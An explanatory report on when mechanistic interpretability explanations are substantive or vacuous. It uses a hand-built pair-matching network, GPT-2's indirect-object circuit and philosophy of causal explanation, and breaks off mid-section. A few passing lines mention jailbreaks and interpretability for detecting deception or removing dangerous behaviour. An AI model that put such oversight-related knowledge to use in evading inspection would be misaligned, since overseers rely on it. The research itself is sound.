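# When Interpretability Explanations of Neural Networks Are Substantive and When They Are Vacuous

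## What a circuit explanation claims and when it is vacuous

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and the computation they carry out. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve its task. Researchers can read every weight and activation and still not know the method.

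They therefore propose explanations and test them, but an explanation can pass its tests for reasons that have little to do with its content. If a different method, a different set of parts, or even a network that never learned the task would also have passed, the result gives no reason to believe this explanation in particular.

### Circuits and interventions

Most explanations of this kind take the form of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. The graph's nodes are the network's components, and its arrows are the flows of information between them. A circuit consists of the nodes and arrows that together produce a particular behaviour. In a language model, the nodes are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

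Researchers test whether a part matters by intervening on it, which means setting its value from outside and letting the rest of the computation run. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the information that a part carries. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results this way, perhaps because zero is arbitrary and later parts may rely on its average output. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the reference set.

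In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a source input, then runs it on a base input with the chosen part's activation replaced by its value from the source run. Ablation can show that a part matters, but an interchange intervention can also show what information the part carries, because the researcher can work out beforehand how the output should change if the explanation is right.

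### A network that matches pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Given two pairs of objects, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), the task is to decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) equals the relation within the second. Psychologists use this task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. An obvious algorithm labels each pair "same" or "different" and then checks whether the labels match.

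The network for this task has hand-picked weights, and each input is 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h = ReLU(x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4, x4 − x3)

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. At most one of h1 and h2 is therefore above zero, and their sum, a = h1 + h2, is the distance between x1 and x2. The sum b = h3 + h4 is the distance between x3 and x4. After one more hidden layer the network outputs

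Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

where Y = 0 means "equal relations" and anything above 0 means "unequal". If both pairs match, a and b are both 0 and so is Y. If only one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, a and b are both 1, the bracket comes to −1.98, and ReLU turns that into 0.

The proposed explanation is that the network runs the algorithm above, with h1 and h2 together holding the result of the first comparison, and h3 and h4 the result of the second. We can test this by running the network on a base input, (0, 0, 0, 0), and a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), then copying h1 and h2 from the source run into the base run. To get the algorithm's prediction, we make the same replacement in the algorithm. The first pair's result becomes "different", taken from the source, the second pair's stays "same", and the algorithm compares the two.

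| Run | First hidden layer | Y | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | equal | equal |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | unequal | unequal |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) with h1, h2 from (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | unequal | unequal |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | unequal | unequal |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) with h1, h2 from (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | equal | equal |

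The patch into (0, 0, 0, 0) is a fairly weak test, since it only reproduces the hidden layer of the source run. The patch into (0, 0, 1, 0) is a stronger test. Without the patch, the base and source runs both output "unequal". With it, the base run outputs "equal", as the algorithm requires when both pairs contain different objects. The prediction holds for all 256 ways of choosing a base and a source from the 16 possible inputs, because Y depends on the hidden layer only through a and b.

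Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a computer to confirm causal abstraction in a larger version of the network, with three shapes as objects, on all 81 inputs and on every combination of a base with one or two sources. Causal abstraction means that interventions on the network have the effects that matching interventions on the algorithm predict. Trained networks are rarely this tidy because they tend to spread a piece of information over many neurons.

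The example also shows what can go wrong with zero ablation. Because h1 and h2 are zero when the first pair matches, setting them to zero overwrites the result of the comparison with "same" rather than erasing it.

### Which algorithm, and which parts

The standard example from language models is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses this task as a test case, partly because the right answer is a single word and success is easy to score.

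A circuit explanation makes one claim about which algorithm the network runs and another about which parts of the network run it. Wang and colleagues state the two claims separately. Their algorithm finds the names in the text, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before, S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other four groups support or modify this process.

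People who accept the three steps could still disagree about which heads carry them out or, if they agree on the heads, about what information passes between them. For example, the S-inhibition heads might transmit the repeated name itself or only the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built inputs in which these two signals conflicted and found that both had an effect, with position having the larger one.

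Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and a claim of faithfulness means little unless it specifies the test. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside their circuit and measured the average margin by which the model's raw scores favoured "Mary" over "John". The margin was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This supports the choice of heads but doesn't directly support the three steps, because the same 26 heads would score 87% under any description of what they do.

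Evidence for the steps has to come from other experiments. To check that name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five words over 95% of the time for name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

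### Replacing the parts, the algorithm or the network

In this report, an explanation is vacuous if it would pass its tests equally well after its algorithm, its parts or the network were swapped for different ones. It is substantive if it loses support when its content is replaced with a genuine rival. Some replacements are only rewordings and don't count as rivals. For example, an algorithm that records "different" wherever the original records "same" is the original with its labels flipped. Both terms apply to an explanation together with a set of tests, so a vacuous explanation can become substantive when somebody runs a better test, without any change in its wording.

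Suppose a researcher has run only the two patches in the table and concludes that h1 and h2 together hold the first comparison. Those patches give no evidence that h2 is needed, because h2 is zero in every run and the claim that h1 alone holds the comparison would also have passed. A source of (0, 1, 0, 0) distinguishes the two claims. Its hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), so copying only h1 into the run on (0, 0, 0, 0) leaves the output at "equal", while the algorithm requires "unequal". Over all 256 pairs of base and source, copying h1 alone gives the right output in 176, or 69%, and copying both h1 and h2 gives it in all of them. Researchers call the share of pairs with the right output the interchange intervention accuracy.

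An alternative algorithm compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then checks whether those two comparisons agree. When the only objects are 0 and 1, this crosswise method and the original both return "equal" exactly when the number of 1s is even. They agree on all 16 inputs, so a test of only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Examining the hidden layer rules out the crosswise method. All four hidden units are zero on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but x1 equals x3 only in the first, so no group of hidden units can hold the result of comparing x1 with x3.

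Testing the network on more inputs would also have distinguished between the methods. If we add a third kind of object with the code 2 and give the network (0, 1, 0, 2), it outputs 0, for "equal", because both pairs contain different objects, whereas the crosswise method gives "unequal". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the general point that success at a task doesn't establish which algorithm produces it, but that careful study of edge cases and failures can rule out some candidates. A researcher who believes that the network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the rest, a condition that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses as identifiability.

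A different network could have a single hidden unit that adds up the four inputs, followed by layers that output 0 whenever the total is even. This network would answer all 16 inputs correctly without comparing anything within a pair. If correct answers were the only evidence for the pair-matching explanation, the explanation would pass for this network too, even though it is wrong here. An interchange intervention shows that it is wrong. If we copy the hidden unit's value from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 1, 0), the total is still 1 and the network still outputs "unequal", but pair matching predicts "equal".

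In practice the stand-in is more often a network with random weights, or the real network with random activations, since it should contain no learned mechanism to find. Barez and colleagues complain that many proposed methods are not adequately compared with such baselines, so it is unclear whether they extract anything meaningful. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes these null baselines in a checklist for circuit claims, along with stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of indirect object identification met most of that checklist, but it lacked runs from several starting points and any exploration of ties, where a pruning procedure could equally well have removed a different part. Without those checks, the reported circuit may be only one of several equally plausible ones.

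### False, incomplete and unhelpful explanations

Vacuity is only one way an explanation can fail, and different failures need different remedies. The claim that h1 alone holds the first comparison is false, because it makes a prediction for the source (0, 1, 0, 0) that the network's behavior contradicts. A vacuous explanation may well be true. The claim that h1 and h2 hold the first comparison was true before anybody patched from (0, 1, 0, 0), but there was no reason yet to prefer it to its rival. Only a test that the rival fails could provide one.

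An incomplete explanation is right about what it covers but leaves out something else that contributes. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. Either circuit is faithful when run alone, but an account that names only one misses half the mechanism. If faithfulness is the only test, such an account is also vacuous about parts, since the other circuit would have scored the same. GPT-2 small has some of this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the margin in favour of "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness score comparable to the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone did not show that anything was missing.

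They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still perform alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for damaging removals found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even the circuit of 26 heads is incomplete by this standard. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance. The remainder can matter a good deal for safety because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

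Finally, an explanation can be true and complete but help nobody. The full list of a network's weights is the extreme case. It determines every output and the result of every intervention, and it is not vacuous, since the weights of a network that computes something else would fail the same tests. But as Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction*, facts at this level give people no grasp of the principles behind the behaviour. A large enough circuit can have the same defect. Simplifying it may make it readable but less complete, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this tension as a main reason interpretability is hard.

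How much an explanation helps also depends on what its readers want to do. Williams and colleagues note that a way of dividing up a network may be useful for controlling its outputs but of little use for detecting deception. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues take the usual aim to be predicting what a system will do on untried inputs. They accept that a network can truly implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense that guarantees control over its behaviour in principle, without this explaining much about how it will generalize.

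## Explanatory relevance as making a difference

Philosophers of science worried about vacuous explanations long before there were trained networks to explain. In the mid-twentieth century, they mostly used Carl Hempel's account, in which explaining an event means giving an argument that it was to be expected. The premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature. Henry Kyburg found an argument that meets these conditions but explains nothing. In his example, a sample of table salt dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, added the example of explaining why John Jones did not become pregnant over the past year by saying that he regularly took his wife's birth control pills.

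Salt dissolves with or without a spell, and men don't become pregnant whether or not they take birth control pills. The argument about the salt would be just as sound if we replaced the spell with a blessing, or with the fact that somebody bought the salt on a Tuesday. The physicist David Deutsch starts from this kind of interchangeability when he asks that explanations be hard to vary. Salmon drew a different lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* quotes his later summary that irrelevancies are harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations. A theory of explanation therefore needs a condition that separates the relevant factors from the rest.

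### Statistical relevance

Salmon's first proposal was to compare probabilities. Let A be a class of cases, B the outcome, and C the factor that somebody cites. C is statistically relevant to B within A if and only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not they take birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women, taking the pills changes the probability, provided that some of the women don't take them. The same factor can therefore be relevant in one class and irrelevant in another. Salmon wanted explanations to divide the class by every factor that changes the probability of the outcome, and by no others. If we want to know whether a man will be alive in ten years, it matters that he is 42, a steeplejack and ill with lung cancer, but not what colour his eyes are or what number is on his licence plate. Dividing samples of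 salt into hexed and unhexed is also irrelevant, because hexing salt doesn't change the probability that it will dissolve in water.

We can try this condition on the pair-matching network. Suppose we add a fifth hidden unit that reads h1 and h2:

h5 = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

The unit h5 is 1 when the first pair matches and 0 when it doesn't. It has to be in the second hidden layer, because no single ReLU unit can compute sameness from x1 and x2. We give h5 no outgoing weight, so it has no effect on anything later in the network. Let A be the eight inputs whose second pair matches. The network outputs "unequal" on half of these inputs overall, on all those where h5 is 0, and on none where h5 is 1. By Salmon's condition h5 could hardly be more relevant to the answer, yet deleting it would not change any output.

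The condition can also miss a factor that matters. The probability of "unequal" is 0.5 over all 16 inputs, and it is still 0.5 among the inputs whose first pair matches, because the second pair is as likely to match as not. So the first comparison, taken alone, is statistically irrelevant to the answer, even though the network can't compute the answer without it. Salmon's full account handles this case because it divides the class by combinations of factors, and the two comparisons together determine the answer. But it can't exclude h5. On every input h5 equals 1 − (h1 + h2), so anything we can predict from the comparison we can predict equally well from h5.

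More generally, different causal structures can produce the same statistical relations, even under strong assumptions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A common cause with two effects can leave the same pattern as a chain in which one event causes a second, which causes a third. In our network, the first comparison is a common cause of h5 and the answer.

Interpretability researchers run into the same limit when they use probes, which are separate classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A probe on h5 would predict with perfect accuracy whether the first pair matches. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.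 Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the point about refusals. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal. Earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

The philosopher Hitchcock recounts that by 1984 Salmon had concluded that explanatory relevance is irreducibly causal. Salmon's new theory explained an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, but tracing connections doesn't settle what is relevant either. A cue stick leaves blue chalk on the ball it strikes, and the ball carries both chalk and momentum into the next collision, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. The problem is worse in a neural network, where nearly every unit has some path of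 nonzero weights to the output and so would count as relevant if connection were enough.

### Changing one unit

James Woodward's interventionism defines causes by what would happen if somebody changed them. In Millière and Buckner's statement of it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the system stay fixed. Woodward also requires an explanation to let us answer "what if things had been different" questions by working out how the outcome would have varied if the cited factors had taken other values. An explanation that cites the spell fails this requirement, because the salt dissolves with or without a spell. So does one that cites h5, because Y stays the same whether we set h5 to 0, 1 or 50.

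The unit h1 does better, though not on every input. On (1, 0, 0, 0) its value is 1, and zero ablation changes the answer from "unequal" to "equal". On (0, 1, 0, 0) the unit h2 carries the difference between x1 and x2, and h1 is already 0, so ablating h1 changes nothing. Raising h1 wouldn't change the answer either. When the second pair matches, Y equals 0.01(h1 + h2), which is positive whenever h2 is, because a ReLU unit can't make h1 negative. Over all 16 inputs, zero ablation of h1 changes the answer on the four where x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

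The replacement value matters too. The average of h1 over the 16 inputs is 0.25, so mean ablation sets it to 0.25.

| Input | Value of h1 | Answer | Answer with h1 set to 0 | Answer with h1 set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | unequal | equal | unequal |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | equal | equal | unequal |

On (1, 0, 0, 0), mean ablation doesn't change the answer, because any value of h1 above zero has the same effect on the answer here. On (0, 0, 0, 0), it introduces a difference between x1 and x2 that the input doesn't contain. Over the 16 inputs, mean ablation changes the answer on the eight where x1 equals x2 and on none of the four where h1 is active. Two researchers who ran different kinds of ablation would report that h1 matters on entirely different inputs.

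Both would be right, because they would have answered different questions, one about h1 being 1 rather than 0 and the other about h1 being 1 rather than 0.25. Philosophers call the alternative, here 0 or 0.25, the contrast. "h1 is relevant to the answer" is shorthand for a longer claim that specifies the inputs and the contrast, and when a paper leaves these out, the reader can't tell what the experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. When researchers ablate a circuit and the behaviour changes, they have measured the effect of that ablation on the prompts they tried, but they have not yet shown that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

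### Subtracting factors and identifying parts

To find what is explanatorily relevant to an outcome, Michael Strevens starts with a true causal model detailed enough to entail it, then deletes statements one at a time as long as the rest still entail the outcome. He makes the remaining statements as general as possible without losing the entailment. Whatever is left in the model made a difference to the outcome.

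To explain the answer "unequal" on (1, 0, 0, 0), we start with the values of all the hidden units. We can delete h5. We can also delete h2, because once h1 is 1, no value of h2 could bring Y down to zero. We have to keep h1, but only as "above zero". We also have to keep h3 and h4 at zero, or extremely close to it. This leaves a description in which the first pair produced a difference and the second pair didn't, which is nearly the one the pair-matching algorithm gives. On (0, 1, 0, 0), the same procedure deletes h1 and keeps h2.

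Deleting a statement about h1 from an explanation leaves the unit's value open, so the remaining statements have to guarantee the outcome for every value h1 might take. An ablation sets h1 to only one new value, so a single ablation that has no effect doesn't show that we can leave the unit out. In the mean ablation on (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, the answer stayed "unequal". A researcher might have struck h1 from the explanation on that evidence, although setting it to 0 would have changed the answer.

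Woodward's condition applies to causes of any kind, including causes outside the system. Carl Craver wanted a condition for being a working part of a mechanism, and he drew it from the practice of neuroscience. On his account, mutual manipulability, a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, some intervention on the component changes the behaviour, and some intervention on the behaviour changes the component. Neuroscientists damage or stimulate a brain area to look for changes in behaviour, and record from the area while someone performs a task to look for changes in the area.

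The counterparts for a network are to ablate a unit and observe the answer, and to change the input and observe the unit. h1 passes both tests. Ablating it changes the answer on (1, 0, 0, 0), and changing the input from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) raises h1 from 0 to 1. If we change the input to (0, 1, 0, 0) instead, the answer changes in the same way but h1 stays at 0, so the result of the second test also depends on which inputs we compare. h5 responds to changes in the input but has no effect on the answer, so someone who only recorded the units' activity would mistake it for part of the mechanism.

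### Dials and switches

A unit can also affect the answer without responding to the input. Suppose we add a unit g that is 1 on every input, and rewrite the output as

Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b) − (1 − g))

When g is 1, the new term is zero and the network behaves as before. If we zero-ablate g, Y is 0 on every input, so the network always answers "equal" and is right on 8 of the 16 inputs. If we zero-ablate h1 and h2 together, the network computes its answer as though every first pair matched, and is also right on 8 of the 16. A researcher who ranked parts by the accuracy lost in ablation would therefore rank g equal to h1 and h2, which together hold the first comparison. The interventionist condition correctly counts both g and this pair as causes of the answer. But h1 and h2 carry information about the input, while g only needs to stay at 1 for the network to work.

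Woodward's idea of causal specificity captures this difference. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch only settles whether we hear a station, while different positions of the dial bring in different stations. A cause is more specific the more finely its possible values map onto different values of the effect. Philosophers of biology have used the idea to ask why some causes in a cell deserve more attention than others, a problem they call causal selection. Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, treats it as one of the foundational topics in causal explanation.

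Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, use information theory to quantify the idea. Their measure is roughly how many bits we learn about the effect from knowing how somebody has set the cause. They show that this isn't well defined until we say how probable each setting is, as our network illustrates. If we hold the input at (1, 0, 0, 0) and toss a coin to set a, the sum of h1 and h2, to 0 or 1, the toss determines the answer, so we learn one bit from knowing it. If we toss a coin to set g instead, we also learn one bit, so the switch looks as specific as the comparison. But if we draw the settings from the values that a and g take over the 16 inputs, we still learn one bit from a, because half of its values are 0 and half are 1, and nothing from g, because its value is always 1.

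Interchange interventions use settings of this second sort, because they copy values from real runs. Copying g from one run to another never changes anything, while copying h1 and h2 changes the answer whenever one run has a matching first pair and the other doesn't. Zero ablation detects both switches and dials because it forces g to a value that g never takes in normal operation. Mean ablation would miss g, because g is constant and so equals its own average, but it could still detect a switch that is off on some inputs.

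The pair-matching network has only two possible answers, so even the first comparison can only select between two outputs. Parts can differ more in how much control they give over the output in indirect object identification, where the output could be any of a great many names. Changing an activation that determines which name the model copies could make the model output any of them. Ablating a part that merely has to be on for the model to produce fluent English would affect the output just as much, but nobody could use that part to choose the name. Such a part can still explain some things. For example, we have to mention g to explain why the pair-matching network ever outputs "unequal".

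### Duplicates and backups

Suppose two marksmen fire at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim. If either had held fire, the victim would still have died, so neither shot seems to have made a difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a case with a backup cause, only one marksman fires, but the other was ready to fire if the first did not, so again the death doesn't depend on the shot that caused it. These are the standard hard cases for any account of causes as difference-makers, and we can build both into the network.

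For a duplicate, we add a unit d = ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the same thing as h1, and let a = h1 + h2 + d. On (1, 0, 0, 0) Y is now 0.02. Zeroing h1 brings it down to 0.01, and so does zeroing d, but the answer stays "unequal" until we zero both. (Each unit on its own does make a difference to the number Y, so the verdict depends once more on what we are explaining.)

To create a backup, we add a unit k = ReLU(x1 − x2 − h1) to the original network, with a = h1 + h2 + k. In normal operation, k is 0 on every input. If we zero h1 on (1, 0, 0, 0), k rises to 1 and Y stays at exactly 0.01. Trained networks can behave similarly, as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small show.

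Strevens's procedure gives a usable result for duplicates. We can delete h1 or d but not both, so which one remains depends on the order of deletion, and Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it survives in at least one of the stripped-down models. Craver's condition has the same problem with duplicates, since it also requires that an intervention on the component change the behaviour.

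Interventionists repair their condition by testing a factor while holding other variables at chosen values. In the backup case, we hold k at 0, its value in the undisturbed run, and then zero h1. The answer changes to "equal", so h1 was a cause. The idle backup k still doesn't count as a cause, because with h1 at its actual value of 1, no setting of k changes the answer. In the duplicate case, zeroing h1 doesn't change the answer if we hold d at its actual value of 1, but it does if we hold d at 0, a value d doesn't have on this input. So h1 is a cause here too, and by the same reasoning so is d.

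If we allowed such settings without restriction, we could hold h2 at 0 on (0, 1, 0, 0). Then h1 would make a difference, and we would have to say that h1 explains an answer it had nothing to do with. Woodward therefore allows the other variables to be set only to values that would leave the outcome unchanged when the candidate cause keeps its actual value. This allows holding d at 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0), because the answer remains "unequal", but not holding h2 at 0 on (0, 1, 0, 0), because that alone changes the answer.

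The repaired condition matches our intuitions about what counts as a cause, but knowing that something is a cause is now less useful for changing the model's behaviour. Before the repair, if h1 was a cause on an input, we could change the answer by changing h1. Now the answer may stay the same unless we also alter something else. Somebody who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model needs to know about the backup, and they can't learn about it just from the fact that h1 is a cause.

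The repair is also hard to apply. We knew which variable to hold fixed because we had built the backup ourselves. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and so about 2 × 10^43 ways of ablating some heads and leaving the others, which is too many to check. Some settings also involve states that no input produces. In the undisturbed network, for example, h1 is never 1 while d is 0. If we use this combination to judge h1, we assume that the rest of the network handles it sensibly. We can check that by arithmetic in a network with a handful of units, but in a trained network, later layers may react to the odd combination itself.

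### Applying these accounts to trained networks

Philosophers who write about interpretability have mostly adopted interventionism and its associated account of mechanisms. Millière and Buckner add that, for an activation pattern to represent a feature, it should carry information about the feature, influence the model's behaviour in a task-relevant way, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Standard probes provide evidence only that the pattern carries the information, and h5 shows that this does not guarantee an influence on behaviour.

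They also report that researchers can deactivate many attention heads in trained language models without much effect on important kinds of performance, and say that these heads appear "redundant or superfluous". An explanation should leave out a superfluous head, like h5. But if it leaves out both copies of a redundant head, like h1 in the network with a duplicate, it omits part of the mechanism. Ablating heads one at a time doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a null result from a single ablation is weak evidence that a head is irrelevant.

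Joshi and colleagues are more sceptical about claims concerning a single case. They use Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, which has correlation at the bottom, the effects of interventions above it, and counterfactuals about one particular instance at the top. A counterfactual question might be what change in the activations would have made a model refuse a prompt that in fact jailbroke it. They hold that such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when the researcher has a specific replacement value, since anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt with that value, as we did with h1. It is much harder to know whether the replacement represents the concept the researcher has named, or whether the result will hold for other prompts.

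The number of "what if" questions an explanation answers can matter more than whether it cites a cause. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the image could correctly pick out the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and text, which let them explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with written labels in other images.

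Kästner and Crook recommend that interpretability researchers borrow methods from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into sub-functions, and localization assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. Ablation helps mainly with localization. It can show that the behaviour depends on particular parts, but it does little to confirm that the behaviour divides into the proposed sub-functions.

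We also have to decide how large the parts should be. Zeroing h1 changes the answer on four inputs, while switching the sum a between 0 and 1 changes it on all 16. Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true decomposition, so on their view this difference doesn't make a the real component and h1 a mere fragment. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one explanation and is itself explained in another, by the opening and closing of ion channels.

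Letting the choice of parts depend on the researcher's purpose is consistent with relevance varying by inputs and contrasts, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom. A researcher who sees the data before choosing the inputs, the replacement value, the size of the parts and the variables to hold fixed can easily make a favoured part come out relevant. Stating those choices before the experiment would remove much of that freedom. Even without this precaution, no combination of choices makes h5 relevant to the answer.

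## Explanations that are hard to vary

An explanation can identify a part that makes a difference without showing what the part does. The unit g from the last section has to stay at 1 for the pair-matching network to work. Suppose one researcher claims that g signals that all four objects have arrived, and another claims it signals that the network is switched on. Both correctly predict that the network will answer "equal" on every input if we set g to 0, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either claim. Interventionism tests a factor by changing it in the system, but to test a description of the factor, we have to change the description and see whether the new one still fits the evidence.

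The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. The unit h5 has no effect on the answer, but the claim "h5 is 1 when the first pair matches" is hard to vary. If we replace "first" with "second", the claim is wrong about the input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the second pair matches but h5 is 0.

### The myth and the tilted axis

Deutsch (2009), in *A new way to explain explanation*, bases a general criterion on changes of this kind. His main example is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that obliges her to return every year. Whenever she returns to him, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, becomes sad and makes the world cold. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false because Australia is warmest when Greece is cold.

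Deutsch thinks that being easy to vary is a worse fault in the myth than being false. We could just as well say that Persephone escaped, and that she returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his realm, which drives the heat up to the surface. This version contradicts the original but predicts the same seasons. If the Greeks had learned that Australia's seasons are the opposite of theirs, they could have added that Demeter banishes the heat around her to the other hemisphere.

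The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Deutsch calls this hard to vary because every detail has a function. We know independently that a surface warms less when it is tilted away from a source of heat, and that the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing in the same direction. Together with the tilt, these facts imply that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory.

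Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much we can change an explanation while its predictions stay the same, as when revenge replaces the contract. External variability is how much we have to change an explanation to fit new data. Elton considers low external variability good, and the tilt does better on the data from Australia because it needs no change, while the myth needs an extra sentence. But Deutsch objects that such a small change is enough to save the myth. To capture this objection, we should also require that a good explanation need large changes to fit data nobody has observed, such as both hemispheres having summer at once.

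### Changing one word at a time

We can vary the explanation of the pair-matching network in the same way. The claim is that h1 and h2 together hold whether the first pair matches. Suppose we replace "first" with "second" and copy h1 and h2 from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 0, 0). The second pair matches in both runs, so the altered claim predicts "equal", but the network answers "unequal". Here is how several variants do over all 256 pairs of base and source:

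| Claim | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 hold whether the first pair matches | 256 |
| h1 alone holds whether the first pair matches | 176 |
| h1 and h3 hold whether the first pair matches | 146 |
| h1 and h2 hold whether the second pair matches | 128 |

Changing one word brings the original claim down to the level of coin-tossing.

From the claim that the hidden layer extracts what the output needs, we can predict only that the network will give the source's answer if we copy the whole first hidden layer from the source run. This also holds in all 256 cases. It would hold in a network with random weights too, because the later layers receive only what the first hidden layer passes on. If the network counted the 1s instead of matching pairs, or used any other algorithm, the claim would need no revision. Both this claim and the specific one score perfectly, so to tell them apart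 we have to see what happens to the score when we change a claim's content.

How hard an explanation is to vary also depends on the evidence it has to explain. If that evidence is only the network's 16 answers, pair matching is easy to vary, because the crosswise method from the first section and the third way of pairing the objects (x1 with x4 and x2 with x3) fit the answers equally well. Pair matching becomes hard to vary when the explanation also has to fit the hidden layer.

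### A framework of explanatory virtues

Deutsch's criterion is part of a framework that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose in *Evaluating Explanations* for choosing between explanations of a network. They were responding to a case in which two groups studying the same algorithmic task produced contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

They first require a valid explanation to meet four conditions. It must be about the network itself rather than, for example, the method used to sample text from it (model-level), and it must refer to real entities inside the network (ontic). It must also trace a step-by-step causal chain to the phenomenon (causal-mechanistic) and make testable predictions (falsifiable). They then compare valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties they take to be reliable indicators of truth. They draw these virtues from four philosophical accounts.

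The Bayesian virtues are accuracy, meaning how probable the explanation makes the observed data; precision, meaning how narrowly its predictions are concentrated; and the explanation's prior probability given background theory. Part of accuracy is co-explanation, which is the extra success an explanation has with observations taken together:

log [ P(x1, …, xn | E) / (P(x1 | E) × … × P(xn | E)) ]

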